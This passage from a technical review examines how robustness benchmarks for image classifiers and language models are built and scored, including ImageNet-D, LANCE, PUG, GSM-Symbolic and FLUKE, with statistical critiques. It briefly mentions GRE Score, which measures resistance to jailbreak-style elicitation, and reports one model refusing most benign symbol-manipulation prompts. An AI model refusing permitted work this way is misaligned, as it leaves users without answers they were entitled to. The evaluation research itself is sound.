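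Li and colleagues tested DeepFace with Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. Accuracy under attack was 65.8% for faces with eyeglasses and 89.0% for faces without, and 72.6% for young faces and 84.4% for old ones. The scores differ in the same direction for both pairs. But they don't report accuracy without the attack, so ordinary errors could account for part of each gap.

### Scores for each class and for language models

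Shah and colleagues compute a separate GREAT Score for each class. "Cat" has the lowest score in 13 of the same 17 CIFAR-10 models, and "dog" has the lowest in the other four. The highest-scoring model averages 0.53, but scores 0.34 for cats and 0.65 for cars. Estimating per-class scores takes more images than estimating an overall average. The bound in *GF-Score* gives an error of ±0.07 for all ten scores at once with 1,000 images per class, and ±0.31 with 50 per class.

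They also report that more robust models treat the classes less equally, since the gap between the best and worst class tends to grow with the overall score. But a model with an average score of 0.1 has little room for a large gap. The pattern reverses on their relative measure, a Gini coefficient like the one economists use for income inequality. The five highest-scoring models have coefficients of 0.11 to 0.14, and the other twelve have coefficients of 0.18 to 0.33.

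They also change the calibration so that it needs no attacks, choosing the temperature at which the scores best match the models' standard accuracies. This lowers Rebuffi_extra's score from 0.465 to 0.330, whereas the original calibration more than doubled it. They report a rank correlation of 0.87 between the calibrated scores and RobustBench, but the calibrated scores they list give about 0.52.

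A deeper problem for anyone studying the trade-off is that this calibration assumes more robust models are also more accurate, at least among models trained with similar defences. Shah and colleagues cite Tsipras and colleagues for this assumption, but that paper argues that robustness and accuracy can conflict. Because the score is tuned to rise with accuracy, it can't serve as evidence about whether more robust models are more accurate.

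Li, Chen and Ho extend the approach to language models in *GRE Score*. They generate text prompts and use a margin in refusal scores, instead of the gap between class confidences, to estimate how well a model resists attempts to elicit responses it should refuse. *Retention Score* is a related measure for models that take both images and text. Both measures aim to rank models by their resistance to manipulation without running the attacks, but neither measures how much standard accuracy a model loses in exchange for that resistance.

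## Generated and edited images as test sets

GREAT Score relies on ordinary pictures of each class. Other researchers generate pictures that should be hard to classify, such as a bench in a swimming pool, and count how many the model classifies correctly. These pictures differ from ordinary ones by much more than the perturbation budgets used in attacks allow, but a person can usually still recognise the object.

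*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) generates images from prompts that pair an object with an unusual background, texture or material. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits real photographs, changing one attribute at a time. *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) places 3D models in scenes and renders them with Unreal Engine, software for making video games.

| Test set | What varies | What stays fixed | Source of the label |
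|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D | The background, texture or material in the prompt | Only the name of the object, since every image is a new scene | The object in the prompt, which people then check |
| LANCE | One phrase in a caption of the photograph | The rest of the photograph, if the editing works | The photograph's original label |
| PUG: ImageNet | One setting of the scene, such as the camera angle | The 3D model and all other settings | The settings of the scene |

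LANCE and PUG provide two versions of the same picture, so they can be used to measure robust accuracy, which requires comparing a model's answers on both. ImageNet-D has no unmodified versions of its images, so accuracy on it is standard accuracy on an unusual set of images.

### How ImageNet-D is built

Zhang and colleagues chose 113 kinds of object that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, a set of photographs that workers took of objects against controlled backgrounds. They paired each kind with each of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, which makes 61,811 pairs. The images then went through four steps.

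1. Write a prompt for each pair, such as "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" or "A backpack made of leather".
2. Generate images with Stable Diffusion, a public model that turns text into pictures. The object in the prompt becomes the label.
3. Show the images to four classifiers, called surrogates because they stand in for models that nobody has tested yet. Keep only the images that all four get wrong. Three of the surrogates are CLIP models (ViT-L/14, a higher-resolution version of it, and a ResNet-50), and the fourth is an ordinary ResNet-50.
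4. Have people check the remaining images.

After graduate students did a first round of checking, paid online workers assessed the quality of the labels. For each image, the workers said whether they could recognise the object and whether the thing in the picture could be used as that object. A "spatula" with a strange texture could pass on either ground. Each batch of up to 20 images included one with an obviously correct label, one with an obviously wrong label and two that appeared twice. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed these checks. The 679 workers who passed reached 91.09% agreement on a sample of the images.

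The finished set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material. For a training experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly, so the finished set is probably less than 5% of all the images generated.

Most of the images in the pool were easy, and ImageNet-D is hard because of the third step, the selection. Before that step, CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.8% of the images with unusual backgrounds, 94.0% of those with unusual textures and 93.8% of those with unusual materials, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs.

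### Scores in 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% | 55.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1% | 12.0% | 60.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 21.9% | 46.1 |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% | 29.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1% | 72.0% | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (13B) | 86.8% | 72.9% | 13.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34B) | 85.8% | 64.8% | 21.1 |
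| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% | 16.8 |

The last five are chat models that accept images, and their scores aren't comparable with those of the first three. A classifier has to find the right answer in a long list of categories, whereas the chat models chose between only two, the correct category and the wrong one in which CLIP ViT-L/14 had the most confidence. Random guessing would score 50%, slightly more than LLaVA did.

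This format also makes the drops look smaller. Suppose a model can identify the correct answer for a share $k$ of the images and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2a-1$. For MiniGPT-4, $k$ is 78% on ImageNet and 44% on ImageNet-D, a drop of 34 points instead of 17. For LLaVA, $k$ falls from 59% to about zero. Pure guessing is a crude assumption, because the wrong option is one that a similar model scored highly. On images with unusual materials, LLaVA is right only 36% of the time, well below chance. This is probably because LLaVA uses the image encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14, which also supplied the wrong option and helped choose the images.

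Kisel (2026) found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that such format choices explain many of the conflicting results about whether chat models classify images better than ordinary classifiers. For instance, easy wrong options inflate a chat model's score. ImageNet-D uses harder wrong options, but choosing between two categories is still much easier than the task CLIP faced.

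### What selection by failure does to the labels

Image generators sometimes fail to follow part of a prompt. If the prompt specifies a spatula but the image shows a ladle, a model that correctly answers "ladle" is marked wrong because the label is "spatula". Keeping only the images that surrogate models get wrong therefore keeps nearly all of the mislabeled images and discards most of the correctly labeled ones.

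Take a pool of 10,000 images in which 2% have the wrong label. Suppose the surrogates fail on 5% of the good images and on 95% of the mislabelled ones:

| Label | Images in the pool | Share the surrogates fail on | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,800 | 5% | 490 |
| Wrong | 200 | 95% | 190 |

Of the 680 images kept, 190 (about 28%) are mislabelled. A model that recognised every object would score only 72% on this set.

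Using more surrogate models can increase the share of mislabelled images in the test set. Correctly labelled images rarely cause many models to fail at once, while a ladle labelled "spatula" counts as a failure for every model that recognises ladles. If the combined surrogates failed on 1% of 9,800 correctly labelled images and 90% of 200 mislabelled ones, the test set would contain 98 correctly labelled images and 180 mislabelled ones, so 65% of it would be mislabelled.

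Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of three other models fell as they increased the number of surrogates from one to eight, with smaller declines after four. They take this as a sign that the images become harder. But they seem to have run this comparison before the human check, in which case a growing share of wrong labels could cause the same decline.

Human checking can remove most of the mislabeled images if it is accurate enough. In the example with 680 images, checkers who catch 90% of the wrong labels and reject 5% of the correctly labeled images leave 19 mislabeled images among about 485, or 4%. If they catch only half of the wrong labels, 17% of the remaining images are mislabeled. The agreement of 91.09% doesn't directly give the error rate in ImageNet-D. If 9% of its labels were wrong, the errors would explain only a small part of the classifiers' drops of 46 to 60 points,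 but they could explain about half of MiniGPT-4's drop of 16.8 points.

### A stress test, not an error rate

Even with perfect labels, accuracy on ImageNet-D would not estimate how often a model makes mistakes on objects in unusual surroundings. It estimates how often a model is right *given that the four surrogates are wrong*. CLIP ViT-L/14 is about 95% accurate on the whole pool and, by construction, 0% accurate on the images kept. (An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 10.2% in one of the experiments, so it is presumably a different trained network from the surrogate.)

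Two equally accurate models can get very different scores on such a set. If both are wrong on 5% of the pool, one that makes exactly the same mistakes as the surrogates scores 0% on the images they failed on, while one that makes its mistakes independently of them scores 95%. The test therefore measures similarity to the surrogates as well as robustness. Three of the four surrogates are CLIP models, so it is biased against CLIP and related models. Despite this bias, CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 21.6%, while a ViT-B/32 trained only on ImageNet, with about the same ImageNet accuracy, scores 8.1%.

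Zhang and colleagues also applied their selection rule to real photographs from ImageNet, which gives a useful comparison:

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs the surrogates got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

The real photographs are even harder than the generated images. Some may be mislabelled, and ImageNet has many similar categories that are easy to confuse. But accuracy drops by about as much on these photographs, which have no generated backgrounds or textures, so most of the drop on ImageNet-D probably comes from how its images were selected.

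A stress test is still useful for finding examples of failure, such as the bench in a swimming pool that CLIP ViT-L/14 labels "swimming trunks". To estimate an ordinary error rate, a tester would have to check a random sample of all the candidate images, including those that the surrogate models classified correctly.

### Editing one thing in a photograph

LANCE keeps the original photograph for comparison. Prabhu and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 15 ImageNet classes in which models are known to rely heavily on context, such as "dog sled" and "howler monkey". One model writes a caption for each photograph, and a language model changes one element of the caption, which can be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the style of the picture. A filter discards edits that would affect the labelled object. Stable Diffusion then alters the photograph to match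 the new caption, and the edited image keeps the photograph's label.

The method also has a control that ImageNet-D lacks. Prabhu and colleagues ran the photographs through the same image generator without changing their captions. If the generator itself caused the models' errors, accuracy would drop on these reconstructions too.

| Model | Original photographs | Reconstructions | Edited images |
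|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

In LANCE, reconstructing the images barely changes accuracy, while editing them lowers it by 4.2 to 8.0 points. These drops are far smaller than those on ImageNet-D, and LANCE does not select images for being misclassified. Background edits affect the models' confidence most. One set of edits exposes a bias in ResNet-50, which recognises a dog sled pulled by huskies but not one pulled by schnauzers.

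Wrong labels can also lower measured accuracy here. Fifteen people examined 50 of the edited images and judged that the original label was still plausible for 95%. One of the failures that Prabhu and colleagues describe is a picture labelled "space bar" in which a stapler replaces the typewriter. Errors on all of the remaining 5% would alone lower ViT-B's accuracy by 4.3 points, out of an observed drop of 6.4, and would account for ConvNeXt's entire drop of 4.2 points. A sample of 50 images is too small to measure the share of wrong labels precisely, but CLIP's drop of 8.0 points is the only one that they could not mostly explain.

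The edits also sometimes change more than one thing. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender. The 15 reviewers rated background edits least successful, at 3.3 out of 5, partly because the generator sometimes changed the wrong region. The reconstructions can't be used to detect such errors because they contain no edits.

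### Rendering the scene

The label of a rendered image is certain because the tester puts the object into the scene. PUG: Animals contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations, or 215,040 images. If a model recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, Bordes and colleagues can attribute the failure to the background. The generators in ImageNet-D and LANCE can't isolate a cause this cleanly. Finding suitable 3D models takes work, though rendering takes only about a second per image.

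PUG: ImageNet is designed for testing existing classifiers. It has 88,328 images of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes, and it varies one factor at a time. Accuracy is lower than on photographs for every factor:

| Model | ImageNet | Camera turned sideways | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 38.1% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 84.3% | 37.5% | 33.0% | 28.5% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
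| Swin | 83.6% | 56.0% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 52.3% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 33.0% | 4.3% |

Swin and the pretrained ViT-B are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but Swin is 12 to 20 points better on every factor in the table. Across the 11 models tested, Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on PUG. This is evidence against a general trade-off between models, though the sample is small.

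These scores don't show how much a change of angle or lighting lowers accuracy, because the published comparison uses each model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs rather than on the same objects in a standard scene. Part of the gap may come from the rendering or the choice of 3D models. The factors are also hard to compare because the designers chose the range of each one. Accuracy is lowest when the light varies, but a narrower range of light intensities would have raised it.

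Bordes and colleagues also made PUG: SPAR, a test set for models that match images to captions. In one test, each image shows two animals, and the model chooses between the correct caption and one with left and right swapped. The ten models they tested were right 53% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Exact control over the scene lets researchers distinguish this difficulty with left and right from a failure to recognise the animals.

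### Increasing the change in steps

A prompt either mentions snow or doesn't, so ImageNet-D can't show how much snow it takes to make a model fail. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, solved this by training small add-ons to Stable Diffusion that work like sliders. Turning up the snow slider adds snow to a scene while mostly preserving its layout. They built sliders for 14 changes, six in weather and eight in style, such as cartoon or tattoo, and generated 192,168 images from 100 ImageNet classes.

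They define a classifier's failure point as the lowest slider setting at which it misclassifies an image. Unlike the margin, the failure point measures the distance to failure along one realistic kind of change. Slider settings have no natural unit, so a failure point for snow can't be compared with one for fog.

The ranking of the models can depend on how strong the style is. An ordinary vision transformer does better than the other models when images look slightly like paintings, but worse when the resemblance is strong. In the cartoon style, many failures occur suddenly at a strength of 1.5, perhaps because the classifiers start predicting "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

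Dünkel and colleagues must remove images in which the slider has destroyed the object, though they don't select images by classifier failure. An automatic filter can introduce the opposite bias to such selection. A filter based on CLIP caught 90% of the images that no longer showed the right class but also removed 36% of the valid ones, especially hard ones, so models looked more robust than they were. Their own filter, which combines CLIP with DINOv2, a model trained without labels, removed 88% of the wrong images and only 12% of the valid ones. In a later human check, about 1% of the remaining images did not show the right class.

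### Newer vision-language models

ImageNet-D has not become a standard test for newer vision-language models, and few scores have been published. A tutorial from the software company Voxel51, *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, compares CLIP with AIMv2, a more recent image model from Apple. AIMv2's better result is weak evidence of progress, because the images were chosen partly by using CLIP models, but not AIMv2.

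Results on other generated images suggest that chat models lose little accuracy merely because a picture is artificial. In *NEMO* (2024), they scored about five points lower on generated pictures of ordinary objects than on real pictures, and much lower when the objects had unusual attributes. *ODE* (2024) reports that such models described objects that weren't there about as often for generated images as for recent pictures from the internet.

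More recent tests mostly distort existing images with fixed programs. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families under 133 distorted conditions. Mild glass blur, which slightly displaces pixels, reduced accuracy on one set of visual questions by about eight points on average, and the worst distortions reduced it by up to 34. Distortions that looked worse did not reliably reduce accuracy more. *LAION-C* (Li and colleagues, 2025) uses six distortions designed to be unlike anything in web-scale training data. They were difficult for Gemini and GPT-4o, although the best models tested matched or beat the best human observers. These results don't include ImageNet-D scores, so they don't show whether newer models have overcome the failures found with ImageNet-D.

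### Using a stress test to study the trade-off

A tester can check whether robustness lowers accuracy by comparing two versions of one model on hard images and on images not selected for difficulty. If a change in training raises accuracy on the hard images and lowers it on the others, there is a trade-off between the two versions. Both sets of images should come from the same generator. Otherwise, a difference between scores on the two sets may only reflect how well each version handles generated images.

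If a test set is used to compare two versions of a model, neither version should have been a surrogate, one of the models whose mistakes determined which images were kept. For example, CLIP ViT-L/14 scores zero on ImageNet-D by design. If a developer retrains it, any change in its mistakes can only raise the score, even if the new version makes just as many mistakes on the whole pool of candidate images.

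One experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to this design. They continued training ResNet-18, which was not a surrogate, on ImageNet alone, on ImageNet plus 111,098 extra copies of its photographs, or on ImageNet plus the same number of generated images that were easy for the surrogates.

| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
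| ImageNet photographs | 59.8% | 24.8% | 10.4% |
| Generated images | 56.6% | 26.1% | 27.9% |

Adding the generated images improved all three scores compared with adding none, so there was no trade-off. But a developer who can add only one set of images must choose, because the photographs give 3.2 points more on ImageNet and the generated images give 17.5 points more on ImageNet-D. Much of the advantage on ImageNet-D may come from exposure to Stable Diffusion images in training. On ObjectNet, which consists of real photographs, the generated images' advantage is only 1.3 points.

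Robustness to attacks can also conflict with robustness to realistic changes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary CLIP with versions trained to withstand small pixel changes. It tested them on images containing misleading words, natural photographs that are unusually hard to classify, and difficult images generated from text descriptions. The robust versions were sometimes more vulnerable to these images than ordinary CLIP.

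## Generated variants of language tasks

SynTextBench can't score a language model that returns only text. A tester can instead generate several versions of a question, work out the correct answer to each, and measure how often the model answers correctly. The changes range from a new name or number to a completely reworded sentence. The result depends on which changes the tester allows.

### Mean, spread and consistency

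Suppose there are $N$ items with $K$ versions each, and $c_{ik}$ is 1 if the model answers version $k$ of item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. Testers report three quantities:

- Mean accuracy is the share of all $NK$ versions that the model gets right.
- Spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across $K$ sets of questions, where each set contains one version of every item.
- Consistency is the share of items that the model gets right in every version, $\frac1N\sum_i\prod_k c_{ik}$.

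Consistency is the closest of the three measures to robust accuracy. Like accuracy under an attack program, it can fall but never rise as the tester tries more changes.

Two models can have the same mean accuracy but very different consistency. For example, on a test of ten problems with five versions each, model A might solve eight problems in all five versions and the other two in none, while model B solves every problem in four of its five versions. Both models solve 40 of the 50 versions.

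| Model | Mean accuracy | Spread across the five sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0 points | 80% |
| B, errors fall at random | 80% | about 13 points | 0% |
| B, two errors in each set | 80% | 0 points | 0% |

The last row shows why spread can't replace consistency. Model B fails at least one version of every problem, but its errors are divided evenly among the five sets, so all five give the same score.

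Consistency also depends on the number of versions. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each version correctly solves all versions of a problem 33% of the time with five versions and 11% of the time with ten.

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) report both measures in *VAR-MATH*. They replaced the constants in American competition problems with variables and derived each answer by hand as a formula. One problem asks for the area of the region $||x|-1|+||y|-1|\le 1$, and its template replaces each 1 with $a$. They generated up to five versions per problem, about 430 questions in all. These are some results on AMC23, a set of problems from a 2023 competition:

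| Model | Original problems | Mean over versions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.4% | 27.4% | 3.1% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9% | 72.0% | 57.0% |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7% | 73.9% | 51.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% |

Skywork and SRPO have nearly the same mean score over the versions. SRPO scores 13 points higher on the original problems, but Skywork is more consistent. The difference in consistency is somewhat uncertain, because both models' consistency figures vary by about four points between resampled sets of answers.

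Yao and colleagues emphasise an average decline of 47.9% on AMC23 for models trained by reinforcement learning. This figure compares consistency over several versions with accuracy on a single version, so it would be large even if the new versions were no harder. The average also includes a base model without that training, which had the largest decline of the six models, 94.5%. For the five trained models, mean accuracy over the versions is only about 10% below the original score.

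### School arithmetic from templates

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known test of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, into templates. A program filled in new names and numbers, under conditions such as keeping the answer a whole number, and computed the answer from the template. It made 50 variants of each question, or 5,000 in total. People reviewed ten variants per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

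Other templates add clauses to the question. One original question asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call whose price per minute drops after ten minutes. The hardest version adds a second price drop and a discount on large bills. In another set, called NoOp, the added clause is supposed to leave the answer unchanged.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, including these five:

| Model | Original 100 questions | Variants: mean and spread | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
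|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% ± 2.9 | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% ± 3.0 | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0% | 82.1% ± 3.4 | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% ± 1.9 | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% ± 1.8 | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the originals, though for GPT-4o the difference was 0.1 points. Changing the numbers affected the models more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training.

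### Sampling noise and larger numbers

Other researchers soon objected that the declines could be due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 88%, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is 3.2 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's decline of 5.9 points is less than two standard deviations. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) tested each of the 25 models separately and found no significant difference for 21. Three did significantly worse on the variants and one did better.

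Even those four significant cases are doubtful. The published results list an identical score and spread on the variants for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two Llama3-8b models also share one result. Gemma-7b and the untuned Llama3-8b are among the four, so two of the significant cases may come from copying errors.

Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a decline (p = 0.047) when they compared seven models together, the largest from each family. With the smallest model from each family, the result was not quite significant (p = 0.078).

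Their other objection is that the variants are harder. In one published template, the original question has 62 toys, but the variants have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues used tests of plain addition to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall decline of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated gap is only 0.8 points. Both estimates cover just one of the 100 templates.

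Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to both objections in a later version of their paper. On arithmetic, they checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's written answers. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a question takes four calculations, that difference lowers the chance of getting them all right from 95.7% to 93.4%, which accounts for about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

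On sampling noise, they accept that the declines are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understood a question would still get it right after a change of names, so random variation is itself a sign of poor reasoning. They show that Gemma2-9b fails some renamed versions of questions it originally answered correctly. This is good evidence of inconsistency, but only a lower score on new questions than on old ones would suggest contamination, and inconsistency doesn't necessarily produce that gap.

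*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a more recent reanalysis, falls between the two positions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models, used a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty between templates, and found a significant effect for eight of them. They also found that the numbers in the variants are larger overall than those in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had described the increase as insignificant. After they adjusted for the size of the numbers, the effect remained significant for only four of the eight models.

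Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the solved examples in the prompt, including two formats in which the model writes a short Python program and a computer does the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant in any of the four new formats. The explanation seems to differ between models. Phi-2's decline disappeared when it wrote programs, so it had struggled with larger numbers. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

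A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that accuracy stayed the same, because with only 100 original questions, a test could easily miss a real decline of three or four points. But the data don't support a general claim that language models fail when the numbers change, and GPT-4o was an exception from the start.

### When an irrelevant clause may be relevant

Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on the NoOp questions, a drop that sampling noise can't explain. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis from the total.

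One possible explanation is that the models took the clause as a hint, since people rarely mention a detail like the size of the kiwis in an arithmetic problem for no reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, describes a test of this idea with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their NoOp questions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant.

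On the unfiltered questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, it fell by at most two points, and no decline was statistically significant. GPT-4o is the most informative case because the post used a version from August 2024, so newer training can't explain why it did well on the questions that passed. Ambiguity therefore probably caused much of its decline on the others.

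However, the filter may have been too strict. It rejected as ambiguous a clause about last month's sale price that a careful reader would ignore. On a similar question from the original study, about what a customer should pay now, o1-preview wrongly applied last year's lower prices. Rejecting such clauses removes valid questions that models find hard, just as the CLIP-based filter removed valid but hard images from CNS-Bench. A second check by Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the declines were still not significant. This second result makes the finding more convincing, but the two checks often disagreed about which clauses were irrelevant.

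### Edits by a language model, checked by people

Templates change only the parts that their designers marked as variable. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range by having GPT-4o edit existing test items. The 17 kinds of edit include spelling mistakes, a switch from active to passive voice, negation, casual style and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore.

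The answer key starts from the original label, but an edit can change the right answer. For the four classification tasks, paid workers first checked that each edited text was fluent and contained the intended change, then labelled it without seeing the original label. Otmakhova and colleagues dropped items that the workers found ambiguous. For arithmetic and instruction-following, the researchers checked the edited items themselves. About 100 items remained for each kind of edit, or 1,700 per classification task and 1,300 for each of the other two.

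The "unrobustness" score $U$ is the percentage of items for which the model gets one version, original or edited, right and the other wrong. It counts changes in both directions, so if editing 100 items makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, $U$ is 20 even though accuracy doesn't change. A model may also answer the same question differently on a second try, so part of $U$ can be random variation unrelated to the edit.

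Otmakhova and colleagues tested three small models, which they fine-tuned for the classification tasks, and the five large models shown here. The table gives $U$ averaged over the kinds of edit.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Following instructions | 10.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
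| Finding what a pronoun refers to | 12.7 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Finding and classifying names | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem before answering, are the most stable on arithmetic. Their lead is small in absolute terms, since a score of 1.6 means about 21 of 1,300 answers changed between right and wrong. The same two models are the least stable of the five on names, where R1 is also less stable than the fine-tuned BERT, which scores 7.4.

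In arithmetic, negation caused the most trouble, with scores from 7 for GPT-5 to 18 for Llama. Many of these edits change the correct answer, and the models often failed to adjust. Otmakhova and colleagues interpret this as a sign of memorisation. Spelling mistakes had little effect, with scores of 0 to 2. Across all tasks, fluent rewordings tended to affect the models more than corrupted text did, so a tester who only adds typing errors may overestimate a model's robustness.

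### From generated sentences to templates

A tester who edits existing items has to decide in advance which changes to try. *SYNTHEVAL* describes a way to look for weaknesses first and build the test afterwards. It targets sentiment and toxicity classifiers, not models that answer in text, but the method needs only their outputs. For sentiment, it has four steps:

1. LLaMA2 7B, a language model, writes 100,000 sentences, each prompted with five words from film reviews.
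2. The same model and the classifier under test both judge the sentiment of every sentence. The 10,000 sentences on which their probabilities differ most form the difficult set.
3. People read the difficult sentences, look for patterns in the classifier's errors and write templates that reproduce them.
4. A program fills in the templates, and the classifier answers the resulting sentences.

The third step avoids the labelling problem that affects ImageNet-D, because people use the selected sentences only for ideas, and the labels in the final test come from the templates.

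One of the 12 patterns is a change of mind, as in "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong," which the template labels positive. RoBERTa-large classifies 10.2% of such examples correctly and DistilBERT 2.8%, although both are over 90% accurate on a natural benchmark. When the writer instead wrongly expected to like the book, the models' accuracy is 57.3% and 44.8%, respectively. The errors are systematic, so one example of each type could reveal much of the problem, but a program can generate thousands to confirm it.

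As with ImageNet-D, these figures aren't ordinary error rates, because people wrote the templates to reproduce known failures. Some labels are also debatable, since a reader who was wrong to call a book awful may still find it mediocre, and the classifiers have no neutral option.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models often do well on altered mathematics problems. In *VAR-MATH*, a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 solved all the original AMC23 problems and had a consistency of 96.4%. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) alters harder competition problems much more than new numbers would, by rearranging their text in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, both open models.

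Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, largely because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Such a test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, although a refusal is weak evidence about whether the model can solve the problem. Some rearrangements also test the ability to read scrambled text. On one set of problems, Gemini was 99% accurate when the words ran back and forth in horizontal lines, but 65% accurate when the same text was laid out vertically.

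Results can differ for computer programs. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests whether models can predict the output of 684 short programs, using the input from a public benchmark and ten new inputs for each program. GPT-5.2 was right on 99% of the original inputs but solved only 56% of the programs for every input. As the earlier example showed, being right on all ten versions is a much stricter measure than accuracy on one. But GPT-5.2's mean accuracy also fell by about 20%, so the stricter measure explains only part of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro was about as accurate on the new inputs as on the original ones.

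Two other studies found moderate declines. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tests eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on multi-turn science tasks. Across the models, 13 kinds of change lowered average accuracy from 88.7% to 83.2%. *Brittlebench* (2026) alters multiple-choice questions. Its average loss varied by type of change, from 0.4% to 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.8% to 9.3% for GPT-5.

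The strongest models no longer break down, as early models reportedly did, when a school problem gets new numbers or an extra clause. They still make avoidable errors on altered questions, and GPT-5.2's results show that a model can score nearly perfectly on a public benchmark but do much worse on fresh inputs.

### Are more accurate models more stable?

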